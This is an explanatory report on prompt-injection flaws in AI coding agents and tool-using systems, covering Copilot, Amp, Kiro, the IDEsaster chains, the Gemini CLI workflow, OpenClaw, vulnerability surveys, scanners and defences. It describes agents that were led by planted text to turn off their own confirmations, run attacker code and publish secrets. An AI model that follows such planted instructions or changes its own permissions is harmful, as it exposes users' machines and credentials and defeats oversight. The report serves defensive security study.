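GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had this weakness (CVE-2025-53773). In the VS Code editor, its agent could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved each change immediately. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, one setting in that folder turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it.

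Rehberger planted an instruction in a source file and then asked Copilot about the file. The agent changed the setting and opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malware. In another demonstration, it downloaded software that put the machine under remote control. Rehberger also hid the instruction in invisible characters, which worked several times but was less reliable. VS Code usually warns users about such characters.

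Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and another researcher, Ari Marzouk, seems to have found it in parallel. These overlapping discoveries suggest that the flaw wasn't hard to find. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), CISA listed no exploitation as of 13 August and rated the potential technical impact "total".

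GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022, a related Microsoft editor, as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. It classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), which describes the outcome better than the cause. The model was allowed to change a setting that only the developer should control, and no tool had pasted text into a command.

The August fix was incomplete. Rehberger had already told Microsoft about other files that the agent could write and could lead to code execution, such as the editor's list of automated tasks. On 27 November, Marzouk announced a way to bypass the fix, in a post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, and said that Microsoft had released another fix (CVE-2025-64660).

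Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept its settings outside the project, in the user's personal VS Code configuration. This is normally safer because most agents can write only inside the project, but Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* explains that Amp could also write elsewhere without approval. Planted text could lead it to add commands to the list it ran without asking, or to add an MCP server to its configuration. Amp would then immediately start the program specified in the new server entry. Rehberger found the flaw in early July, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report.

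Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon's AWS, could also reconfigure itself. AWS fixed the flaw by 5 August in version 0.1.42 without issuing a CVE, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. A company that tracks flaws by CVE number could easily have missed it. Rehberger had advised AWS to make Kiro ask before it writes files, and to move the list of approved commands from the project to the user's profile. Moving the list helps only if the agent can't write to the profile, as the Amp case shows.

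AWS's later bulletin about Rehberger's reports, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), emphasises that the attacks required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file", through commands that could run without confirmation. These conditions are real but not very reassuring, because a developer can intentionally open a file without knowing that it is malicious, and reading files during a chat is most of what people use these products for.

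Better models have not made confirmation unnecessary. The Stack reported that when GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot's chat extension, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks best, but he could still trick it reliably. He thought developers might eventually be able to require fewer confirmations, but not yet.

### IDEsaster

In the attacks on Copilot and Amp, the agent changed its own permissions. Marzouk spent six months looking at what else an agent could change in a code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE). The results, published in December 2025 as IDEsaster, included more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, according to The Hacker News.

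Each chain begins with a prompt injection. The agent then does something that needs no approval, such as writing a file in the project. Finally, a legitimate editor feature reacts to the file and causes the harm. Marzouk therefore looked for editor features that run a program or contact a website because of what a file contains.

| What the agent writes | What the editor does | Products with a CVE | Products without one |
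|---|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to an outside schema | Fetches the schema, which can send data to the attacker's site | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| An editor settings file | Runs a program named in the settings | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code |
| A workspace configuration file | Applies settings that lead to code execution | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

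In the data leak, the editor fetches a schema to check that the data file has the right format, which is as routine as a browser fetching an image. The editor makes the request, so the agent doesn't need a tool for contacting websites. An operator who had removed the agent's web access could still have lost data this way.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of these products ignore the underlying editor when they consider threats, and treat its features as "inherently safe because they’ve been there for years". The features had been reasonably safe as long as only the developer, or someone the developer trusted, could change the settings. An agent could now change those settings on behalf of whoever had written the text it was reading. Similarly, Semantic Kernel's download function became dangerous when a label let the model call it.

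To guard against settings written by strangers, VS Code prompts developers to confirm that they trust a newly opened folder, and disables some features until they do. Datadog Security Labs notes that these protections end once the developer agrees, and that Cursor turns this restricted mode off by default because it interferes with the AI features. Even where the prompt appears, the developer answers it before the agent starts work, so the developer can't take into account a settings file that the agent writes later.

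Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable to several of the chains. This is less surprising given that many of the products build on the same few editors, and it doesn't measure how often a model would follow the planted text. The two chains that run code also required the agent to write files without approval. Agents could do this by default inside the project folder, so a developer could be exposed without choosing an unsafe setting.

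The flaws in Cursor, Roo Code, Junie and Zed have CVE numbers, as do two of the three Copilot chains in the table. Anthropic instead addressed the Claude Code findings with a security warning. It couldn't change the features of the editors that developers use alongside Claude Code because it doesn't make them, but a warning protects only the people who read it and act on it.

Marzouk also advised developers to use these agents only with projects and files they trust. That rules out some of their most useful work, such as assessing the security of an open-source library, because a person who asks for an assessment presumably doesn't trust the library yet. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, from mid-2026, describes an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when a user asks for such an assessment. Instructions planted in the library led the agents to run the attacker's code. The institute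 demonstrated the attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5.

A settings file can also cause harm without a model being involved. The command-line version of Codex started programs listed as MCP servers in a repository's configuration without asking the user (CVE-2025-61260). Anyone who could change the right files in the repository could therefore run commands on the machine of a developer who started Codex there. An attacker who can get an agent to edit such a file has a new way to exploit this old kind of flaw.

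### Agents in build automation

Software projects also run agents on servers, where no developer is watching. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, offers a service called GitHub Actions that starts a workflow in response to an event in a project. For example, a workflow might build and test the program when a contributor opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Workflows often hold secrets, such as tokens for changing the repository or publishing a new release.

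Maintainers have begun to add agents to these workflows to label issues, summarise discussions and suggest fixes. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project. If the workflow starts an agent for each new issue, a stranger's text reaches a program that has the project's credentials without anyone approving it.

Rein Daelman of Aikido Security, which sells scanners for such problems, disclosed this pattern in *PromptPwnd* at about the same time as IDEsaster. *PromptPwnd* describes an attack on the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI. The workflow inserted each issue's title and text into a Gemini model's prompt. The agent had a key for Google's AI service, a token for Google's cloud and a GitHub token that could read and change issues and pull requests.

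Google's developers had taken a standard precaution against command injection by passing the issue's title and text to the workflow as environment variables, so the shell would not interpret punctuation in them. This worked as intended, but the model still read the text and could follow instructions in it.

They had also restricted the agent to a few commands, mainly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The restriction didn't prevent the leak because editing an issue publishes text. Daelman's planted instruction led the agent to replace the issue's text with two of its own secrets. An attacker could then have read them in the issue without running any code on Google's server.

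Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and never obtained a working Google token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido calls the case the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise build automation. The workflow was real, but researchers only demonstrated the flaw and did not attack Google.

Aikido also says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern. Daelman had confirmed a way to exploit only some of them, and some could be attacked only by people who already had collaborator rights.

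Other agents have safer default settings. The GitHub workflows for Claude Code and Codex normally run only when someone with write access to the repository triggers them. Daelman reports that if a maintainer turns this check off so that outsiders can use the agent, an attacker could almost always get a privileged GitHub token from Claude Code. Keeping the issue out of the prompt did not prevent this, because the agent could fetch the issue with its own tools. Codex has a second safeguard that removes administrator rights, so a maintainer would have to weaken both settings to make it vulnerable.

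Criminals have attacked build automation. Shortly before Daelman's report, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 stole secrets through infected software packages. The attackers got their first credentials from two projects, AsyncAPI and PostHog, through a flaw in a GitHub workflow. Daelman does not describe any AI agent in that attack, so it is evidence that criminals want these credentials, but it is not evidence that they have used prompt injection to get them.

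*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) provides a more realistic test than earlier benchmarks, which only simulated the agent's tool calls. Its framework creates temporary repositories and runs live GitHub workflows in them, so the tests include the permissions and defaults that GitHub actually applies. In Daelman's cases, these settings often determined whether an attack was possible. The study covers workflows that start an agent on an outsider's contribution without human approval.

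Daelman recommends giving the agent fewer tools, especially none that write to issues or pull requests, and keeping outsiders' text out of the prompt where possible. If a workflow must use the model's output, other programs should treat it as untrusted code. Maintainers can also restrict the network addresses from which a GitHub token works, so a stranger who reads a leaked token can't use it. Withholding the cloud token would be simpler still for an agent that only sorts issues.

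### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands and work with code repositories, so it can do much of what a coding agent does, but anyone who can message its owner may be able to get it to read their text.

The agent's configuration has been a target since early 2026. MITRE (2026) describes an attack in which one click on a malicious link let an attacker take over the host machine (CVE-2026-25253). The web page used cross-site request forgery to change the agent's settings, which then let the attacker escape the sandbox. As in the Copilot attack, the attacker first weakened the agent's restrictions, but here the web page changed the settings directly, without needing a model to follow injected instructions.

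OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a May advisory for OpenClaw, states that the model "is not a trusted principal" and that a guard in the code separates it from the operator's lasting configuration. The guard had a flaw, which OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2026.4.23. They kept the severity at "high" even though only the agent's owner could reach the vulnerable function. That rating makes sense because the agent can make requests its owner never intended. Copilot and Amp lacked this separation when Rehberger tested them.

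Secure Blink reported that a researcher later combined three other OpenClaw flaws into a chain that begins with a WhatsApp message. Once the model acts on the message, the remaining steps exploit ordinary software flaws. OpenClaw filters the environment variables it passes to the programs it starts, because some of them can make a program run extra code, but the filter let dangerous variables through. The chain then used a Git feature that can run other commands, and finally got past the limits on which host folders the sandbox could reach. The researcher was able to steal credentials and run code on the host.

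Two official records match the first two flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-62199* (2026) classifies the faulty filter as an incomplete blocklist (CWE-184), the same weakness as in Semantic Kernel's old search filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62199* (2026) scores it 8.8 under CVSS version 3 and 8.7 under version 4. The Git flaw is CVE-2026-62200. According to both records, the affected feature must be enabled and reachable. Neither mentions prompt injection; they describe a "lower-trust caller", which could be a person or program with limited rights as well as a misled model. The evidence that a chat message can trigger the whole chain therefore comes from the researcher's demonstration, which used flaws that OpenClaw's developers had already patched.

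The chain is easy to confuse with Claw Chain, a set of four OpenClaw flaws that the security company Cyera had disclosed in May. SecurityWeek reported that Cyera's attack starts with code already running inside the sandbox, which an attacker can get there in several ways, such as prompt injection or a malicious plugin.

Version 2026.6.6 fixes both the filter and the Git flaw. The first public description of the Git flaw named 2026.6.1 as the repaired version, and NVD's *CVE-2026-62200* (2026) shows the correction. Anyone who updated only to 2026.6.1 still needs 2026.6.6.

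## How common these flaws are and how they are found

Researchers who attack products such as OpenClaw and Copilot choose their own targets and mostly publish their successes. Their reports show that combined chains work, but not how common the underlying flaws are. Surveys of public vulnerability records and automated scans of large amounts of code provide better evidence of how common they are.

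### How many recorded flaws need a model

Ma and colleagues took all 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They searched three public databases for flaws in these components and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers worked out how an attacker would exploit each flaw. They labelled the flaws independently, discussed their disagreements, and counted a flaw as LLM-in-the-loop only if there was enough evidence that the attack needed a model.

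Only 41 flaws, or 1.4%, met that standard. Another 75 were in software from the wider language-model ecosystem but could be exploited without a model. One of these, CVE-2024-7034, was a path traversal flaw in the chat interface Open WebUI that an attacker could exploit through ordinary requests. The other 2,772 flaws were unrelated to language models. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 flaws that Ma and colleagues cite, a model was a necessary step in exploiting 11, or 0.9%.

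| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs it as code or an expression | 20 | LangChain's maths component |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 | LlamaIndex |
| It selects a tool or supplies the arguments | 7 | `mcp-markdownify-server` |
| An interface displays it unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT |
| A program parses it or acts on it unsafely | 3 | vLLM |

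Four catalogue entries for injection and code execution (CWE-94, 89, 74 and 77) account for 65.9% of the 41 flaws. The ecosystem flaws look more like those in other software, with many cases of path traversal, cross-site scripting and resource exhaustion.

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical. That is a larger share than in any of the groups Ma and colleagues compared them with, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. This doesn't show that involving a model makes a flaw worse, because nearly half of the 41 let an attacker run code, which scores highly in any software. Bounties may also draw researchers towards the most serious flaws.

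The records cover 2023 to 2025, so they omit flaws disclosed in 2026, including many in MCP servers and coding agents.

### How well coding agents repair them

Ma and colleagues also measured how often AI coding agents could fix the flaws. They tested 20 pairings of five repair agents with four models. A patch succeeded only if the program built, resisted several variants of the attack and still worked normally. The tests replayed fixed harmful model outputs instead of running a live model, so they checked whether the code was safe once a model had been misled.

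The pairings fixed an average of 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points lower than their average for the ecosystem flaws. Sixteen of the 20 pairings scored zero in at least one category, and each of those sixteen scored zero on generated queries, tool actions or unsafe display.

Those zeros are less striking than they seem because the categories are small. Only four flaws involved unsafe display, and two of the repair agents could attempt only two of those because they handle only Python projects. The choice of model also made a large difference. With the repair agent OpenHands, GPT-4o fixed 3 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22. GPT-5.2-Codex is now about a year old, so current models would probably do better.

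LLM-in-the-loop flaws seem harder to repair than ordinary ones. The developers' own patches for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for ecosystem flaws. The odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, but only 22% lower after Ma and colleagues adjusted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language and severity.

Depending on the repair agent, 27% to 44% of failed patches kept the program working but left some route open to the attacker. Another 11% to 25% blocked the attack but broke something legitimate. A developer who runs only the original attack, or only the program's normal tests, could accept either kind of patch.

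### Searching code for dangerous paths

Many scanners for these flaws use static taint analysis, which searches a program's code for paths from a source to a sink without running the program. Run-time tracking instead follows the data while the agent runs.

VIPER-MCP, Sun and colleagues' scanner for MCP servers, starts from the parameters of each tool's handler, the function that runs when the model calls the tool. It traces these values through the program's variables and functions, and raises an alert if one can reach a dangerous call without passing through a sanitizer, code that makes the value safe for that call. The alert may identify only a file, so a second pass works out which tool contains the flaw.

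For example, `lanhu-mcp` has a tool for project messages that takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses the number in a file path. The developer expected digits, but the code accepted any text, so a crafted value could make the tool open a file outside the intended folder. The source is the web address, the sink is the call that opens the file, and the missing sanitizer is a check that the project number contains only digits.

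A tool's description may give no sign of such a flaw. Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer desktop, had a file-writing tool that pasted the file path into commands run with administrator rights. A scanner that checked only the description would have classified it as an ordinary file-writing tool.

Function calls are harder for a scanner to trace in agents than in many conventional programs. An agent's code often looks up a tool by whatever name the model returned, so no line directly calls the vulnerable function. Python makes such indirect calls easy to write and hard to trace.

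*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, a scanner for remote code execution flaws in AI applications and the frameworks behind them. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that, in early results, LLMSmith found 13 flaws in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution, and vulnerabilities in 17 of 51 applications. These results were early evidence that the danger extended beyond a few badly written demonstrations.

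Two years later, a separate team tested LLMSmith on 20 popular agent applications. Liu and colleagues report in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* that it produced 342 alerts, of which only 10 were real flaws. LLMSmith connected functions by matching their names, which sometimes linked unrelated code. It also flagged values that no user could control and overlooked checks that developers had written themselves. It missed 25 real flaws, 16 of them because it recognised only three dangerous functions. The team was comparing LLMSmith with its own tool, AgentFuzz, but a developer using LLMSmith would still have had to sort through many false alarms.

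### Confirming an alert by running the agent

An alert shows that harmful data could travel from a source to a sink. To check this, researchers run the program with a model, monitor the dangerous function, and record a flaw only if their test input reaches that function. Sun and colleagues also require a visible effect, such as the contents of a file the tool should not be able to read.

An alert may not lead to a working exploit because the model may choose a different tool. Sun and colleagues found that the model also often rewrites a suspicious argument into a harmless one before making the call. The environment can prevent exploitation too, and Wu and colleagues note that an SSRF flaw may not trigger if the network blocks outgoing requests or the target requires a password. A vulnerable tool may therefore be impossible to exploit in its current setting but become exploitable if someone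 changes the network rules or the model.

Running the agent removes most false alarms, but a test that doesn't trigger a flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe. AgentFuzz examined 828 calls to dangerous functions, and Liu and colleagues manually reviewed 83 of those it had classified as safe. Users could not control the data in 78, and strict checks protected another four. The last was a real flaw in the coding agent Devika, which stored the harmful text and used it only in a later exchange. If the sample is representative, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws, though a single case is a weak basis for that estimate.

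Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable MCP servers and 130 that experts had judged safe. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes servers without examining their code, wrongly flagged 43.1% of the safe servers and missed 63.8% of the vulnerable ones. A Cisco scanner that relies on tool descriptions and server settings wrongly flagged 24.6% and missed 73.1%. VIPER-MCP flagged none of the safe servers and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable ones.

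The test favoured VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. It missed ten servers, all because they contained types of flaw it doesn't check for, so those ten must have come from the 63 discovered independently. It therefore missed about 16% of those 63, which is still much better than the overall results of the other two tools.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for paths from a model's output to dangerous functions. Developers confirmed seven flaws and fixed five. Their confirmation is a different and useful kind of evidence because it shows that the people responsible for the code considered the behaviour a flaw.

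### What the scans found

Four tools published since 2025 have confirmed flaws by running the software.

| Tool | What it examined | Confirmed flaws | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz (2025) | 20 agent applications with a web service | 34 | 23 |
| ChainFuzzer (2026) | 20 agent applications with 998 tools | 365 | Not given |
| VIPER-MCP (2026) | 39,884 repositories of MCP servers | 106 | 67 |
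| AgentLens (November 2026) | 5 coding agents | 44 | 12 |

The studies in the table report very different rates of flaws for agents and MCP servers. ChainFuzzer found flaws in 19 of its 20 agent applications and AgentFuzz in 14 of 20, while VIPER-MCP found fewer than three for every 1,000 MCP server repositories.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers scanned. Sun and colleagues collected nearly every public MCP server they could find in three programming languages, whether or not anyone used it. The other teams chose popular applications, and those in the ChainFuzzer study averaged 50 tools each. VIPER-MCP also looked for only three types of flaw (command injection, SSRF and path traversal) and could test only servers it could start in isolation. Its count is therefore a minimum for the servers it scanned.

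Detection methods matter at least as much. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer tested 13 of the same applications, but ChainFuzzer reported more than ten times as many flaws overall. ChainFuzzer follows data through several tools, and 302 of the 365 flaws it found required more than one tool. Command injection was the most common type, with 121 cases, followed by SSRF with 97, code injection with 79, SQL injection with 45 and template injection with 23.

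VIPER-MCP and ChainFuzzer may also have counted different things. Sun and colleagues exclude tools meant to run commands, but Wu and colleagues' example of an agent that downloads and runs a patch appears to end in such a tool. Wu and colleagues locate the flaw in the combination of tools, so an agent with one powerful tool and many ways to pass it input can have many flaws.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also looks for attacks that take several steps. The tool maps an agent's components, known weaknesses and defences, then tests possible attack paths in conversations of up to five turns. It derived 70 paths in five coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and confirmed 44 flaws. It confirmed more flaws than AgentFuzz on both Langflow, a tool for building agents (11 compared with 3), and Aider (8 compared with none).

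The team also tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, might have included some of those flaws. But without AgentLens, the model found two flaws in each of two runs and none in another, so memorization probably explains little of the result. Nobody knows how many flaws the five coding agents contain, and the OpenClaw result suggests that AgentLens missed some.

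Finding these flaws takes little time or money. VIPER-MCP needed an average of 15 minutes per server, AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent, and AgentFuzz's model use cost at most $6.90 per application. Developers can afford to run such tests before each release, but attackers can also afford them and have access to the same open-source code.

### Who the attacker is

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker is a user of the agent who types the harmful request, so an AgentFuzz result doesn't necessarily describe the kind of combined chain that starts with a stranger's email. The assumption is realistic for an agent on a company's web server, where one customer might take over the machine or read another customer's data. It is much less realistic for an assistant on someone's own laptop, because its user can already run commands there.

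VIPER-MCP assumes an attacker who may control the chat itself or only some text that the agent processes. Wu and colleagues count these two cases separately. Users triggered 225 of their 365 flaws, and outside text, such as a web page, triggered the other 140. SSRF was the only type that outside text triggered more often than users did (53 cases to 44), perhaps because web pages contain many addresses for an agent to fetch.

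The 140 are the better evidence about indirect prompt injection. The other 225 show that the tools are unsafe, and some could probably also be exploited through outside text, but the count doesn't show how many.

Wu and colleagues were also trying to make each attack work. In a sample of their confirmed flaws, the first version of a harmful input took effect in only 18% of trials, and they needed variations to raise the rate. A confirmed flaw means that a persistent tester succeeded at least once. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to fix, but a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed.

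All of these scans cover open-source software because the tools need to read the code. Closed products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot have had similar flaws, but outsiders cannot scan them in the same way. Their makers may employ more security staff, or the products may have flaws that fewer people can find.

### Evidence of real attacks

The researchers confirmed the flaws in their own test environments. There is much less public evidence that criminals have exploited comparable flaws. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaws in Copilot's settings, Cursor's diagrams, or the 2026 flaws in Semantic Kernel's search filter and CrewAI's search tools when it assessed them.

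These assessments are weaker evidence than they may appear. Some were made within days of the flaw's publication, which left little time for anyone to exploit it or detect an attack. An attack through an agent can also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the agent uses its own account and permitted tools, and the data may leave from a server that the victim's employer can't monitor, as in ShadowLeak.

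Criminals may also have had easier options, such as the ordinary workflow flaw behind Shai-Hulud 2.0. If companies fix such workflows while adding more agents, prompt injection could become the easier option. The scarcity of recorded attacks so far is therefore a weak reason to leave a known flaw unpatched.

### Disputes about what counts as a flaw

A CVE number works well for a missing path check, which developers can fix in a particular version. It is less clear how to handle cases where an agent follows instructions it should have ignored.

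Several of the 12 CVE numbers from the AgentLens study are for this second kind of problem. One covers Roo-Code following malicious instructions in a project's README file (CVE-2026-81834). Another covers Aider writing insecure database code because it followed a planted coding standard (CVE-2026-10176). Neither description involves a tool mishandling an argument. If following planted text is enough for a CVE number, almost every agent could have one, and developers could not fix the problem with a single patch.

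Aider's SSRF flaw (CVE-2026-10177) is a less clear case. Aider fetched an internal address without checking where it led, which is a conventional mistake. But Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches an address, and in the test the user's own instructions included the request, so one could reasonably argue that the user approved it. Lv and colleagues reply that the confirmation doesn't check the destination, and that a user who sees an unfamiliar address in a project's documentation may not know it belongs to an internal service.

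In another entry from the same study, Roo-Code could send a login code over an unencrypted connection (CVE-2026-81836). This involves no injected text and would be an ecosystem flaw under Ma and colleagues' definition, so not all 12 CVEs are evidence about prompt injection.

The disagreement extends to MCP itself. In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a report on the protocol, and the reply was that the behaviour it criticised is by design. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't settle who should prevent the harm. For example, an MCP client by design normally starts a local server by running the program named in its configuration, but Codex received a CVE number for doing so without asking the user. Each product that uses a risky protocol feature may need its own safeguard, and a product that lacks one may or may not get its own CVE number.

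Companies also differ in how they handle similar reports, so some of the IDEsaster findings have CVE numbers and others don't. A single flaw can also have two numbers. According to the security company JFrog, another researcher independently found the flaw in Vanna's charting feature and reported it through Huntr, so it appears as both CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826.

The number of CVEs each agent has may reflect how its maker classifies reports more than how safe the agent is. A buyer comparing two agents would learn more by asking each maker which outside text can reach which tools, and whether anyone has tested those paths.

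## Validating what the model passes to a tool

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C mainly warns against an assumption common among web developers, that prompt injection can be prevented in the same way as SQL injection. A parameterised query works because a database handles instructions and data differently. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

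David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" it. A language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

A model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data could still learn one well enough to follow almost no planted instructions, so the risk need not stay high. Verifying that it has learned this is harder. A programmer can read a parameterised query and see that no value will change its structure. Nobody can check a model that way, so the evidence that it resists injection consists of attacks that failed, and the next attack may succeed.

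A complete fix also does little good until developers use it. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

### How much training helps

Models have become much better at resisting injection. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested newer models with techniques similar to Pedro and colleagues' chatbot attacks, none of the techniques worked.

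OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model it built to generate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own tests. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds would fall from about 85% to 10% if the attempts were independent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

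Outside tests also show large differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The model's family and training method mattered more than its general capability.

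The security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from competitions like this one. The estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Fable 5.1 it was 1.0%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The comparison is rough because the companies tested with different safeguards. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

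Developers can't assume that a more capable model will resist injection better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 but 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model in the same family.

### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark of known attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that scan text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

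Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could use each detector's confidence score as feedback in their automated attacks on it. The results therefore show how much a defence can withstand, not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

They also draw a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training made models meaningfully resistant to attacks only if researchers kept generating new ones during training. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red seems close to this approach, which may explain some of Astra's improvement.

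Anthropic reports a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker, optimised on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 scenarios. When extra software inspected tool results for injected instructions, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36, but the share of successful attempts fell from 57% to 13%.

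The 38 figure needs context because a safety classifier passed about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the extra software, every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. This is good evidence that training helps, but a user of the product would have been exposed to the older model too. Anthropic considers the test much harsher than a real attack, since real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection with every attempt.

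### The boundary that code can enforce

Training helps models separate instructions from data in a prompt, but they still do so unreliably. A tool call consists of a function name and some values, and ordinary code can check those values before the tool runs. The code applies the same rule every time, no matter how the attacker worded the planted text.

A developer can therefore plan for the worst case, that an attacker controls every argument. Web developers have faced that problem since the 1990s, because anyone can type anything into a form. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call checks in the application's own logic the most important protections because they don't depend on the model's compliance. Ready-made checks may not be enough. Among the validators offered by the Guardrails AI framework, the researchers found only one, for SQL, that applied directly to their attack classes.

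A tool has to check a value in the form the dangerous operation will use. If a tool checks a file path and then decodes the path or follows a link, it may open a different file from the one it approved.

### What each remedy checks and where it fails

A parameterised query makes the database treat a value such as the surname O'Brien as data, never as SQL, without inspecting its contents. But databases accept parameters only for values, not for the names of tables or columns. A tool that lets the model choose which column to sort by therefore needs to check that choice against a list of permitted names.

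If the model writes the whole query, the application has to parse and check it, as LangShield does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend a list of permitted tables. The parsing check can fail if the parser interprets the query differently than the database does, or if a query that appears only to read data calls a function that changes data.

Formulas and search filters need a similar check on their syntax, such as Semantic Kernel's allowlist of code elements. An allowlist limits what a formula can do but not how much computation it takes. If the list allows exponentiation, a formula of a few characters can produce a number with hundreds of millions of digits, so the program also needs limits on computation time and the size of results.

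Starting a program without a shell prevents command injection but not argument injection. The developer also has to ensure that the program can't parse a value as an option, and avoid programs that run a command named in an argument.

To validate a file path, the tool resolves every symbolic link and ".." in it, then checks that the resulting canonical path is inside the permitted folder. This can still fail if someone swaps the file for a link after the check but before the tool opens it. The check also doesn't protect sensitive files inside the permitted folder, such as Git's settings.

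Checking a web address takes several steps:

1. The tool accepts only web addresses, which excludes those that point to local files.
2. It looks up the numerical address of the destination and refuses private, internal and metadata addresses.
3. It connects to the exact numerical address it approved, which CrewAI's first check failed to ensure.
4. If the site redirects the request, the tool repeats the whole check for the new address or refuses to follow it.

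Because these steps don't prevent leaks to public sites, a tool that needs only a few sites should permit only those.

The simplest way to avoid unsafe deserialization is to use a format such as JSON that holds only plain data. JSON isn't enough if the program adds its own way of describing objects, as LangChain did. A program that has to rebuild objects should check each class against an explicit list before creating any of them. This check fails if creating an object of a permitted class does something dangerous, as with the LangChain class that sent a web request.

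XML, another common data format, has a feature that can make the parser insert text from a file or web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario in which a model writes XML for an older business system and an attacker gets the model to use this feature to read a local file. Turning the feature off in the parser prevents this attack, whatever the model writes.

The right way to encode output depends on whether the text goes into the body of the page, a link or a script. An interface that shows the model's headings and tables can't encode everything, so it needs a list of harmless formatting to keep and a separate limit on which sites can supply images.

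### One tool before and after repair

Suppose a letting agency's assistant has a tool, `add_photo`, that adds a picture to a property's web page. Each of the tool's four arguments reaches a different dangerous operation.

| Argument | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| `listing`: 4071 | Pastes the value into an SQL query | Accepts only a whole number and sends it as a parameter |
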